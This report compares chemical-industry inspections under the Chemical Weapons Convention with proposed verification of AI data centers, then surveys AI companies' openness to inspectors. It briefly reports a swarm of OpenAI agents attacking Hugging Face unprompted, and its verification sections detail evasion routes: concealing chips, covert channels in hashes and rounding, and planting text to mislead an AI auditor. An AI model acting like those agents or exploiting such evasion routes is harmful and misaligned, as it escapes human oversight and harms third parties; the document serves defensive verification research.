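*The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, traces the industry's change of attitude to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) began supporting talks on a chemical weapons ban in 1978. Its members no longer made such weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales, and opposing one would look terrible.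 The CMA also expected to get a better treaty by taking part in the talks than by waiting for a finished text.

Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on April 15, 1997, that the association had started with many of the same concerns as critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its top priority was to protect confidential business information.

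In 1987, the CMA's board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty. Senior executives from ten companies formed a group that met regularly with American officials. In 1989, diplomats met chemical companies from around the world at a conference in Canberra. Trade associations then set up a forum that advised the negotiators in Geneva. Company experts helped write the procedures for inspecting commercial plants and the forms companies would use to report their production.

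The CMA also tried out the inspections on its own members. Five trial inspections had taken place by May 1992, most of them at commercial plants, according to its letter in the Senate committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). By 1997 there had been seven.

In June 1991, the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections than the negotiators had planned. The draft treaty focused on plants that handled chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and most of those were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections at any plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients, as long as the procedures protected business secrets. This would have spread the burden more evenly and kept each plant's chance of a visit low. Washington first supported the idea, then narrowed it because it would have brought routine inspections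 to highly sensitive military sites. The final treaty covers more plants than the earlier draft but fewer than the industry wanted.

### What inspectors may see and what they may keep

The treaty sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how easily someone could turn them into weapons. Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves and their closest ingredients, which few companies handle. These are the rules for most other commercial plants:

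| What the plant handles | Notice before a visit | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited commercial use | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: ingredients with wide commercial use | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals, in large amounts | 120 hours | 24 hours |

No plant in the table can receive more than two routine inspections a year, and a country's plants in the last two rows can receive no more than 20 a year combined. American officials expected about 1,900 such plants to file reports, so the average one had at most about a 1 percent chance of a visit in any year.

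The government and the OPCW normally work closely with the owner of a Schedule 2 plant to negotiate an agreement on which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may check and where they may take samples. If a plant uses a secret catalyst, for example, the owner could offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but not of the mixture in between.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex protects what the OPCW learns from company reports and inspections, at both civilian and military sites. The annex is as binding as the treaty's main articles, according to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs, must classify it by sensitivity, and may show it only to staff who need it for their work. Its employees sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The OPCW's head can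 discipline anyone who leaks and, in serious cases, waive that person's immunity from prosecution.

The annex does not compensate companies for losses from leaks. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, though a commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. OTA reported that American companies might want their own government to pay for the damage, but the government would have to accept that liability voluntarily.

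### Money, reputation and familiar rules

Some opponents thought the companies mainly wanted to sell more chemicals. Spring (1996), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, suggested in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the CMA might hope for sales of dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called similar charges shameful. OTA did find that the treaty might eventually loosen some American export controls, which would give the industry a strong incentive to support it. But William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, testified that the controls on Iran and Libya would stay even if those countries joined the treaty.

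Companies also stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out of the treaty, which makes its members restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-members. The CMA estimated that $500 million to $600 million a year in imports and exports was at risk, according to *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), a White House fact sheet. Another, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, describes the $600 million as sales. Even if all of it were exports, it would be only about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports. The CMA had also begun supporting a ban six years before the United States presented its draft treaty. Fear of losing trade therefore explains the industry's urgent lobbying in 1997 better than its original decision to support a ban.

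The evidence that companies cared about their reputation is stronger, because some turned down business. In 1990, two chemical companies refused to sell the US Army an ingredient it needed for new chemical weapons, according to HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*. The Army could not meet its production deadline without the ingredient, and within weeks the United States offered the Soviet Union a halt to production.

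Large companies were also used to inspectors. At one manufacturer with about 50,000 employees, some 1,700 people already spent most of their time meeting American regulators' demands for data. Compared with that, an occasional OPCW visit under rules the industry had helped write would add little work.

Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who opposed the treaty, told the Senate committee that big companies cope with regulation so well that it can protect them from smaller competitors. There is little evidence that the prospect of such protection motivated the CMA to support the treaty. A third of its members had annual sales below $100 million, and the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members were typically small, also supported the treaty.

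### How many companies would it affect?

Supporters and opponents gave very different figures for the treaty's reach in the United States.

| Who supplied the figure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| OTA, 1993 | At least 10,000 plants making organic chemicals above the reporting threshold |
| Heritage Foundation, 1996 | More than 7,700 plants that might have to report or admit inspectors |
| Steve Forbes, magazine publisher, 1997 | Up to 8,000 companies |
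| Commerce Department, 1997 | About 2,000 sites that would report, and about 40 routine inspections a year |
| CMA, 1997 | About 200 sites that would both report and be open to routine inspection |

New exemptions probably explain much of the difference. By 1997, officials expected to exempt oil refineries and makers of plastics, explosives, beer and wine. More than 90 percent of the remaining sites would only have to fill in a two- or three-page form.

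The opponents' cost estimate is harder to interpret. Spring wrote that the treaty could directly cost American businesses as much as $200 million a year. Forbes and the National Center for Public Policy Research, in *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), gave the same figure as the yearly cost to the United States or its taxpayers, so somebody may have mislabeled it.

### The case against inspection

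Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a small Texas company, made the most convincing objection at the hearing. Johnson thought the paperwork was manageable but expected an inspector who watched one of Dixie's reactors to learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients and purification method. Johnson said a maker of bulk chemicals could survive this because anyone can license the methods for making products like ethylene, and companies compete on plant size, location and the cost of raw materials. Dixie, however, made specialty chemicals in small batches using methods it had developed itself and did not sell.

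Reinsch replied that Dixie would face no inspection for at least three years. After that, officials would help the company write an agreement to keep inspectors away from its secrets. His answer was reasonable if the inspector was honest and had a clear list of forbidden areas, but Johnson was worried about what a knowledgeable visitor could work out just by looking.

Other objections were weaker. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil company, predicted reporting costs of up to $500,000 a year, although the rules exempted refineries and the company admitted it did not fully understand the treaty. The head of Sterling Chemicals wrote that giving foreign inspectors almost unlimited access to its methods was unacceptable. This surprised Webber, because another Sterling executive had signed the CMA's letter supporting the treaty the day before.

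Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, argued that the CMA could not speak for thousands of smaller companies that had never heard of the treaty. Many small companies did know little about it. In 1993 the government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their new obligations, and only 110 took part. But the National Federation of Independent Business, which the treaty's opponents had claimed as an ally, denied opposing it and did not expect it to affect its members, according to the White House's *Business backs the CWC*.

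The National Center for Public Policy Research claimed that government trial inspections showed companies would lose confidential information. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave the Senate committee evidence for this claim, quoting Ray McGuire, a chemist at the laboratory. In one trial, inspectors collected soil and water near buildings where rocket propellant was made. From the samples, the laboratory could usually tell whether the propellant was for long-range or shorter-range weapons, and identified some classified ingredients.

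McGuire noted that many of the techniques in that trial would not be relevant to treaty inspections. But at one commercial chemical plant, the treaty's main instrument for identifying chemicals was enough to detect a product at least three weeks after production had ended. At another, it was enough to reveal the product and some details of how the company made it. In at least the second case, the samples came from outside the buildings.

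These results show that unrestricted sampling can expose trade secrets. They are weaker evidence about inspections under the final treaty, because it lets a host limit the analysis to listed chemicals. Bailey thought the more likely danger was a spy who secretly wiped a surface with a handkerchief and took it home, which that limit would not stop. Each side reported conclusions from its own trials that supported its position. Webber said the CMA's trials had shown that the requirements were manageable, but gave the committee no measurements to compare with McGuire's.

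The Senate approved the treaty nine days after the hearing, with conditions.

### Routine inspections since 1997

The OPCW has carried out more than 3,000 inspections of the chemical industry, according to Diplomat Magazine. It used to plan 241 a year, but cut back during the pandemic and planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. Reporting affects far more organizations than inspection does. Britain's national authority alone collects data from about 350 each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

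In *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written for a 2008 review of the treaty, the International Council of Chemical Associations reported no major problems with how the OPCW had protected confidential business information. It also called the inspections practical and flexible. The council's members made about 80 percent of the world's chemicals. Companies have good reason to complain about leaks, so the report is meaningful evidence that the OPCW protected their secrets. But some thefts could have gone unnoticed, and a company that lost a secret might not know whether an inspector, an employee or a hacker had taken it.

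The associations also complained that companies in some countries faced stricter rules than their competitors elsewhere, because more than half of the treaty's members had not yet passed the laws it required. They warned that modern control rooms display a plant's temperatures, pressures and reaction times on screens. Unless the company managed those screens carefully, an inspector could learn more in the control room than by walking through the plant.

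The associations saw routine inspections as a way to build confidence rather than detect violations, and wanted governments to handle suspicions through challenge inspections. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the companies' good experience comes entirely from the milder, routine kind. They might have been less satisfied with inspectors who expected to find a violation.

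### Why drug companies resisted

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In the 1990s, its members began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections, and American drug companies resisted an important part of it. Their trade group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. That treaty probably placed few demands on many PhRMA members, partly because it exempted plants that made organic chemicals by biological processes.

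Drug companies had a bad experience with foreign inspectors in 1994, when Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an arrangement that let Russia, Britain and the United States check one another's biological sites. The State Department handled the visit poorly, which made the industry warier of inspections. American trial inspections in 1995 and 1996 found that information loss was a problem, while British trials found that managed access could offset it, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*.

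PhRMA accepted some inspections. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) sets out a joint position of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, a group that wanted a strong protocol. Both accepted annual reports on relevant sites and, if the member states voted for them, investigations of suspected violations. But PhRMA opposed visits to plants that nobody suspected, the kind of inspection that chemical companies had found easiest to accept. It thought the value of these visits did not justify the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

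The two groups also agreed that plant managers, not the government, should decide what inspectors could see at private sites. Managers know which information is secret and how to answer an inspector's question without revealing it. But they may also have the strongest motive to hide a violation, so the government would have had to check their decisions.

In July 2001, the United States rejected the protocol. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The industry's objections helped weaken the draft, but they were only one cause of its failure. The Pentagon and the CIA wanted to protect secret research on defenses against biological weapons. Iran demanded an end to export controls, and Russia sought definitions that would have narrowed the ban, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts.

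A group of scientists with decades of experience in drug companies disagreed with PhRMA. They concluded that inspectors could tell a legitimate plant from a disguised weapons plant without taking trade secrets. American drug plants already admit federal safety inspectors who can arrive unannounced, read the records and stay as long as they like. The group gave the biological treaty's draft protocol a D because it allowed too few inspectors and too little time. The Center for Strategic and International Studies published the group's design for new trial inspections, but by 2011 the government had not run any. The treaty still lacks a robust way to assess compliance, according to NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

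### What separated the two industries

The biological weapons negotiators borrowed their managed access rules from the chemical treaty, so both industries were offered nearly the same protections. The wording of those protections therefore cannot explain why the chemical industry accepted routine visits and the other refused them.

A stronger explanation is the value of what an inspector could take. Bulk chemical companies earned their profits from large plants and cheap raw materials, which no inspector could carry away. A single strain of bacteria can represent much of a biotechnology company's investment, and Congress recognized in 1999 that losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Dixie, a chemical company whose secrets were more like a drug company's, also objected, which supports this explanation. In any other industry, the companies most likely to resist are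 those whose advantage lies in a small, easily copied secret.

Chemical companies had a history with poison gas and could improve their reputation by welcoming inspectors, while drug companies had no such history and feared that a visit would make the public suspect them. An industry is therefore more likely to accept inspections if the public already distrusts it, or if visits are so routine that they don't raise suspicion.

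Chemical companies also had more to lose than drug companies by refusing, because they would have lost trade if the United States had stayed out of the treaty. Klotz and colleagues mention no such penalty for drug companies. The loss would have been small for the chemical industry as a whole, so a trade penalty may be a better reason to finish a deal than to start one.

The US government's attitude probably mattered most to the outcome. Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton all backed a chemical weapons treaty, and officials spent years working out the details with the CMA. In 2001, parts of the government had their own secrets to protect from biological inspectors. If the government had wanted the biological protocol as much as the chemical treaty, PhRMA's objections might have led to a compromise on routine visits instead of a rejection.

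## How could inspectors check a data center without learning its secrets?

Under managed access, the owner of a data center could cover or close off parts of it during an inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host of a chemical inspection do. This would work well when inspectors are checking things they can count. It is less useful for checking what the computers are running, which inspectors most need to understand once frontier training has resumed.

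### Managed access, measure by measure

The screens that staff use to run a cluster are the easiest thing to hide. They can show the names of jobs, who ordered them and how busy each chip is. The owner can switch them off without affecting inspectors who only need to count chips. But if inspectors need to find out what the chips are doing, they lose some of their best evidence, and the owner has to offer them something else in its place.

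Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the use of escorts from nuclear arms control. Escorts would control where inspectors go, so the route could avoid the site's weak points and halls used for military work. But if the owner alone chose the route, it could leave out any hall where it was cheating. Inspectors would need to help choose the route or have another way to check the halls they skip, such as a meter on the power cable.

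Random selection should work better on racks, which look alike, than on laboratory rooms. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 racks in a data center contain undeclared chips. If inspectors choose 300 racks at random and the owner opens only those, the other 4,700 stay closed, and inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the owner packs its undeclared chips into five racks, the chance falls to about 27 percent, so inspectors would probably miss them.

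Inspectors could add up chip-hours from a data center's logs without learning who the customers are if the owner replaced each name with a code number and blacked out the job descriptions. The times when jobs run are harder to hide, and a sudden rise in use could still reveal a military customer. The owner could report only daily totals, but these are easier to falsify than a detailed record.

### Why software is harder to inspect than chemicals

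A deleted program leaves far less evidence behind than a chemical does. An owner could stop a forbidden job and start a permitted one before inspectors arrived, and the chips would look the same. Inspectors therefore need records made while jobs are running.

Sampling is also riskier in a data center than in a chemical inspection. A wipe from a drain, tested only for listed chemicals, reveals little about the radar in the next room, but inspectors sampling a training run may have to take the training code itself. Taking a smaller sample does not solve this, because a few pages can contain a valuable method.

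The chemical inspectors' instrument, which can report only whether a banned chemical is present, suggests a way to inspect a data center without learning its secrets. Nuclear scientists have built similar devices. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, cites one called CIVET, which measures a warhead's radiation but shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. In most of the AI designs, too, a machine examines the secret and people see only the result. The owner then has to be sure that the machine sends out nothing else, and the inspectors have to be sure that the result is true.

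### Cameras, chip counts and meters

The simplest equipment is a camera in a case that shows whether anyone has opened it. Baker and colleagues borrow two rules from nuclear inspections to keep cameras and meters from being used for spying. Inspectors read the devices on site, under the supervision of the data center's owner, so the devices don't transmit recordings to another country. The owner may also take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. These rules would have made it much riskier to hide antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment. Inspectors could also check a new building during construction, which would give them less reason to search it for hidden rooms later.

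Attestation can help inspectors count chips. It lets a chip prove to an outsider that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates, as *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains. Inspectors would still need to check the racks, because an operator could keep undeclared chips from attesting.

Power meters can show how long the chips were active without revealing code or data. Inspectors would compare those hours with the work the owner declared. Suppose an owner declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations, on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 50 percent of that speed, which Baker and colleagues say is common in training, the run needs about 556,000 chip-hours. If the meters show 694,000, the owner may have used the other 138,000 for a secret job, or may have run the declared job at 40 percent of full speed,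 which would take the same number of hours.

An honest but inefficient owner could therefore look like a cheat, and would have to reveal more to clear itself. Finer measurements might show whether the owner is cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips drew, including during training hidden inside declared serving. But a rival could also learn more about legitimate work from finer measurements, which is the problem Daley describes.

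A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, would give inspectors much better evidence but put the owner's secrets at much greater risk. Data moves between servers so fast that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only samples. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps inside a data center would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to its upfront cost. That cost is probably acceptable, but during training the traffic between servers includes corrections to the model's weights, which owners want to keep secret. Owners would have less to fear from taps at the edge of the building that recorded no readable data.

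### Fingerprints instead of copies

A hash makes this possible. It is a short string of fixed length that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. An owner that hands over a hash today therefore commits itself to a record without showing it. If inspectors ask for the record next month, an edited version will not match the hash.

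*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this to everything that enters or leaves a data center. All outside cables run through a gateway, and physical monitoring ensures there is no other connection. Each packet of data has a header, like the address on an envelope, and a cheating owner could hide messages in its unused or freely chosen parts. The gateway first cleans the traffic by setting those parts to zero or overwriting them with random numbers. Both sides contribute to each random number, so neither can choose it. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code.

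A processor that the inspectors trust then computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends the hashes out on a separate optical fiber, while the owner keeps the contents. A glass splitter with no electronics sits on the fiber and gives the owner an exact copy of what the inspectors receive. The owner computes hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match the ones sent to the inspectors.

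The splitter matters because neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya reports that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts. Two governments might never agree on whether a chip had been altered this way, but the splitter is a piece of glass that both can examine under a microscope.

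### How much could a spy send through the hashes?

Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, so that it fills one terabyte. The gateway sends a million hashes a day. At 32 bytes each, they total 32 megabytes. If a spy took over the link completely and sent pieces of the model in place of the hashes, copying it would take:

10¹² bytes ÷ (3.2 × 10⁷ bytes a day) = 31,250 days, or about 86 years

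Limiting the amount of data sent out protects weights but not algorithmic secrets, because a training method is small enough to leak much faster. A 10-kilobyte description of the method, a few pages of text, would fit in 313 hashes, which the link sends in 27 seconds. Even if the link were cut to 1,000 hashes a day, the theft would take only seven and a half hours.

The owner's check of every hash would catch a string that contained part of the recipe, because each piece of traffic has only one correct hash and that string would not match. The owner needs to check each string before it leaves the building, because nobody can take back a stolen recipe. In the gateway design, the hashes pass through an owner-controlled device that removes any signals hidden in their timing. The same device could hold each batch until the check is complete.

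The inspectors' processor could still leak a little information by deliberately producing a wrong hash, because the resulting fault would itself be a signal. Cankaya counts each fault as one bit, the equivalent of a single yes or no, and proposes a limit on how many the owner should tolerate. A spy might convey about 20 bits per fault by choosing which of a million hashes to spoil. At that rate, stealing the 80,000-bit recipe would take 4,000 faults, or more than 30 years if the owner tolerated ten a month.

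Correct hashes also leak some information. Their number shows how much traffic the site handles, which could reveal when a military customer is busy unless the owner adds filler traffic to keep the rate steady. A rival that already had a file could hash it and look for a match, but this would be difficult because the gateway hashes slices of traffic that may not line up with whole files.

### Re-running work in a mutually verified data center

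A hash shows that a record has not changed, but the record could still describe a forbidden job, so somebody has to examine at least a few of the records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this in a mutually verified data center. Both sides would check it, and its computers could process secret material without revealing it to either side's rivals. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a future treaty may cover even those uses, so they want a system those agencies could accept.

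Baker and colleagues describe a similar facility, which they call a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, so they can believe the results. The owner supervises the operators and controls the outer room, blocking unauthorized cables and radio signals and checking that nobody leaves with a storage device.

Cankaya would put at least three sets of computers in the facility, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. The check would go as follows:

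1. The inspectors pick hashes at random from the ones they have received.
2. The owner brings the matching data into the facility, along with the model and a description of how the job ran.
3. Each set of computers confirms that the data matches the hashes, re-runs the job and compares the output with the record.
4. Each set checks whether the job was allowed, for example whether it was training or serving users.
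5. The sets compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves on a link that both sides can watch. If they disagree, no verdict leaves and an investigation begins.

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of falsified records they want to be able to detect, not on the size of the data center. With 3,200 random checks, they have a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who falsified one record in a thousand. Almost none of the owner's records therefore enter the facility.

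Re-running training takes more computing power than re-running an answer to a user. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors choose two consecutive saved copies of the model and repeat the training between them. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips and saves a copy every hour. An inspector with 1,000 equally fast chips would need just over four days to repeat one hour of training. If the owner saved a copy every six minutes, repeating one interval would take ten hours, but the owner would have to store ten times as many copies.

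Even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits and sometimes a word in the answer. If inspectors tolerate small mismatches, a cheating owner can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips this way in under three days. Inspectors who know this will want more access. The owner could reassure them by recording the hardware, software and grouping of requests for each job, so that the re-run rounds in the same order. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with about four billion weights, far smaller than frontier models.

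### Who chooses the questions?

The owner's computers can confirm that a verdict is correct, but a correct verdict can still reveal a secret. If a training method depends on a setting with 1,024 possible values, an inspector could find the right one with ten yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it above 512?" The answers would all pass the owner's check because they would be true.

The two sides have to agree on which questions inspectors may ask and how much data may leave the data center. But if the owner sees the exact tests in advance, it can prepare a run that passes them and still breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some tests secret while strictly limiting what information those tests can output. The owner still faces some risk, but much less than if inspectors read its code.

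Inspectors may also need to follow up on something odd, which a fixed test cannot do. A human inspector would remember what they saw inside the facility, but the owner could wipe an AI auditor's memory after it investigated. Cankaya describes a design in which an AI system reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A cheating owner could plant text in the files to mislead the auditor, so inspectors would need evidence that it can resist such tricks.

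The location of the facility also affects whether an owner would accept it. If each data center had its own, sensitive data would never have to leave the site, even in encrypted form. But more facilities would need guarding, and the inspecting side's computers in each of them would handle weights and customer data. One shared facility would be easier to protect, but owners would have to send their secrets there. Harack and colleagues discuss putting it on neutral ground. A government worried about sovereignty might prefer this because fewer foreigners would work on its territory, while a company would probably rather keep its weights on site.

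### Checks inside the chip, and checks by mathematics

With confidential computing, the check would run on the AI chip itself. The chip hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner, and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic, according to Baker and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds it better suited to checks on a single chip than to certifying a full frontier training run.

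Both sides would also have to trust the chip's designer, so Washington would have to rely on Huawei's security or Beijing on Nvidia's. There is good reason to doubt that security even without sabotage, since Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips are much easier to replace.

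A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a shared facility, because it proves mathematically that a computer performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used. These proofs are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed about 2,000 word fragments. The same chip could do the processing itself in less than a second. Most such systems also require the owner to publish the model's basic structure, which may itself be secret.

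### What each design asks of the two sides

| Design | What the owner must trust | What the inspectors must trust | What still leaks | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed cameras and chip counts | That the devices contain no hidden transmitters | That nobody has faked the seals or footage | Site layout, number and type of chips | Almost at once |
| Power meters | The same | Their estimate of how efficiently the owner works | When chips are busy, and perhaps the type of work | Meters exist, but the analysis needs work |
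| Hashes at a gateway | The glass splitter and its own check | Their own processor, and that no other connection exists | Amount of traffic, and a few bits through faults | Parts exist, but the full system needs testing |
| Mutually verified data center | The sealed facility and its own computers | Their own computers there | Whatever the agreed questions reveal | A few years, with serious effort |
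| Confidential computing | The chip's maker | The chip's maker | Agreed results, or much more if the chip has a flaw | Single-chip checks first |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and its own software | The mathematics, and that the records are complete | Usually the model's structure | Too slow for routine use on large models |

The "few years" in the table is Harack and colleagues' estimate for the whole system of monitoring devices and a mutually verified data center. They judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues agreed that owners could probably evade the technical checks until researchers made substantial progress.

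Engineers have since begun to build some of the parts. A software simulation of the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues handled 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built a device that cleans traffic at that higher speed, so the gap is probably an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports speed tests of hashing on several kinds of hardware.

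Tests of complete systems are still small. The one-rack pilot at Amodo Design combines network taps with re-running work. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on racks of H100s. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the methods, and publishes both failures and successes. This is better evidence than a company's test of its own product, but an owner in these trials has far less to lose than a state with military secrets. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed that the first version should combine add-on devices with a checking cluster whose output is limited.

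Until the technology is ready, people could do some of the checking. Baker and colleagues suggest letting an employee read the parts of the owner's declaration that concern the employee's own work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but unable to see the screen. The employee would tell the inspectors whether the declaration was accurate. This could begin quickly and would reveal far less than giving inspectors read access to a whole company, but loyal or frightened employees might lie.

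The methods closest to ready suit a halt better than a restart. While all frontier training is banned, inspectors can answer many of their questions with chip counts, cameras and meters, without exposing weights or training methods. After training resumes, they need something like the mutually verified data center to check permitted runs confidentially. If no such data center is ready, either the owner lets inspectors read its code or the halt continues.

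## Would AI companies let inspectors in?

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators, some of whom see unreleased models and internal records. But the companies chose these evaluators themselves and negotiated the terms. No leading AI company appears to have offered similar access to inspectors from another country.

### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and nearly 1,400 by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

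The signers were worried about AI systems taking over the research that produces their successors. They wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a collective slowdown (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

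OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed this message. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The endorsements committed the companies to very little. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies, and a company could support research on inspection tools without agreeing to an inspection.

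The number of signers may matter more to inspectors than the endorsements do. MIRI's researchers estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The signers could amount to more than a quarter of that staff, though some work at smaller companies and others may not be technical. Inspectors would probably find at least some people inside each company who wanted them to succeed.

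### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress, giving two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models, without being told to.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, so they could check its safety promises and examine how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with rules that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

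Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. It already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives its evaluators.

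In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in Amodei's view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Under this plan, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

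Amodei, the chief executive who has done most to promote outside evaluators, opposes the halt in training that would have to come before any deal to resume it in exchange for inspections. He does want international rules that governments can verify, which might require foreign inspectors. But a Chinese inspector who read Anthropic's code could help China catch up, which is what Amodei most wants to prevent.

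### The other companies

Amodei promised employee-like access, and Altman matched the promise the same day. Later in September, OpenAI said outside groups would assess its models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

Google and Meta have let outsiders test models they had not released. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they took part in a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that each company provided its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, has also suggested that he supports managing the pace of AI, according to IFP.

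There is less evidence about the big cloud companies. METR lists Amazon among its past partners in pilot risk assessments, but METR can test a model without entering a data center that holds customers' work. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) mentions Microsoft employees among the letter's signers, though their signatures do not bind the company.

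xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, is missing from both METR's pilot and its list of partners. That is only weak evidence of reluctance, since xAI may work with other evaluators. Leicht does warn that part of the frontier industry is not on board with pacing, and that one major developer's refusal could leave almost as much risk as before.

### What evaluators get to see

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting inspectors in. It announced in October that METR had started to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information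 such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models.

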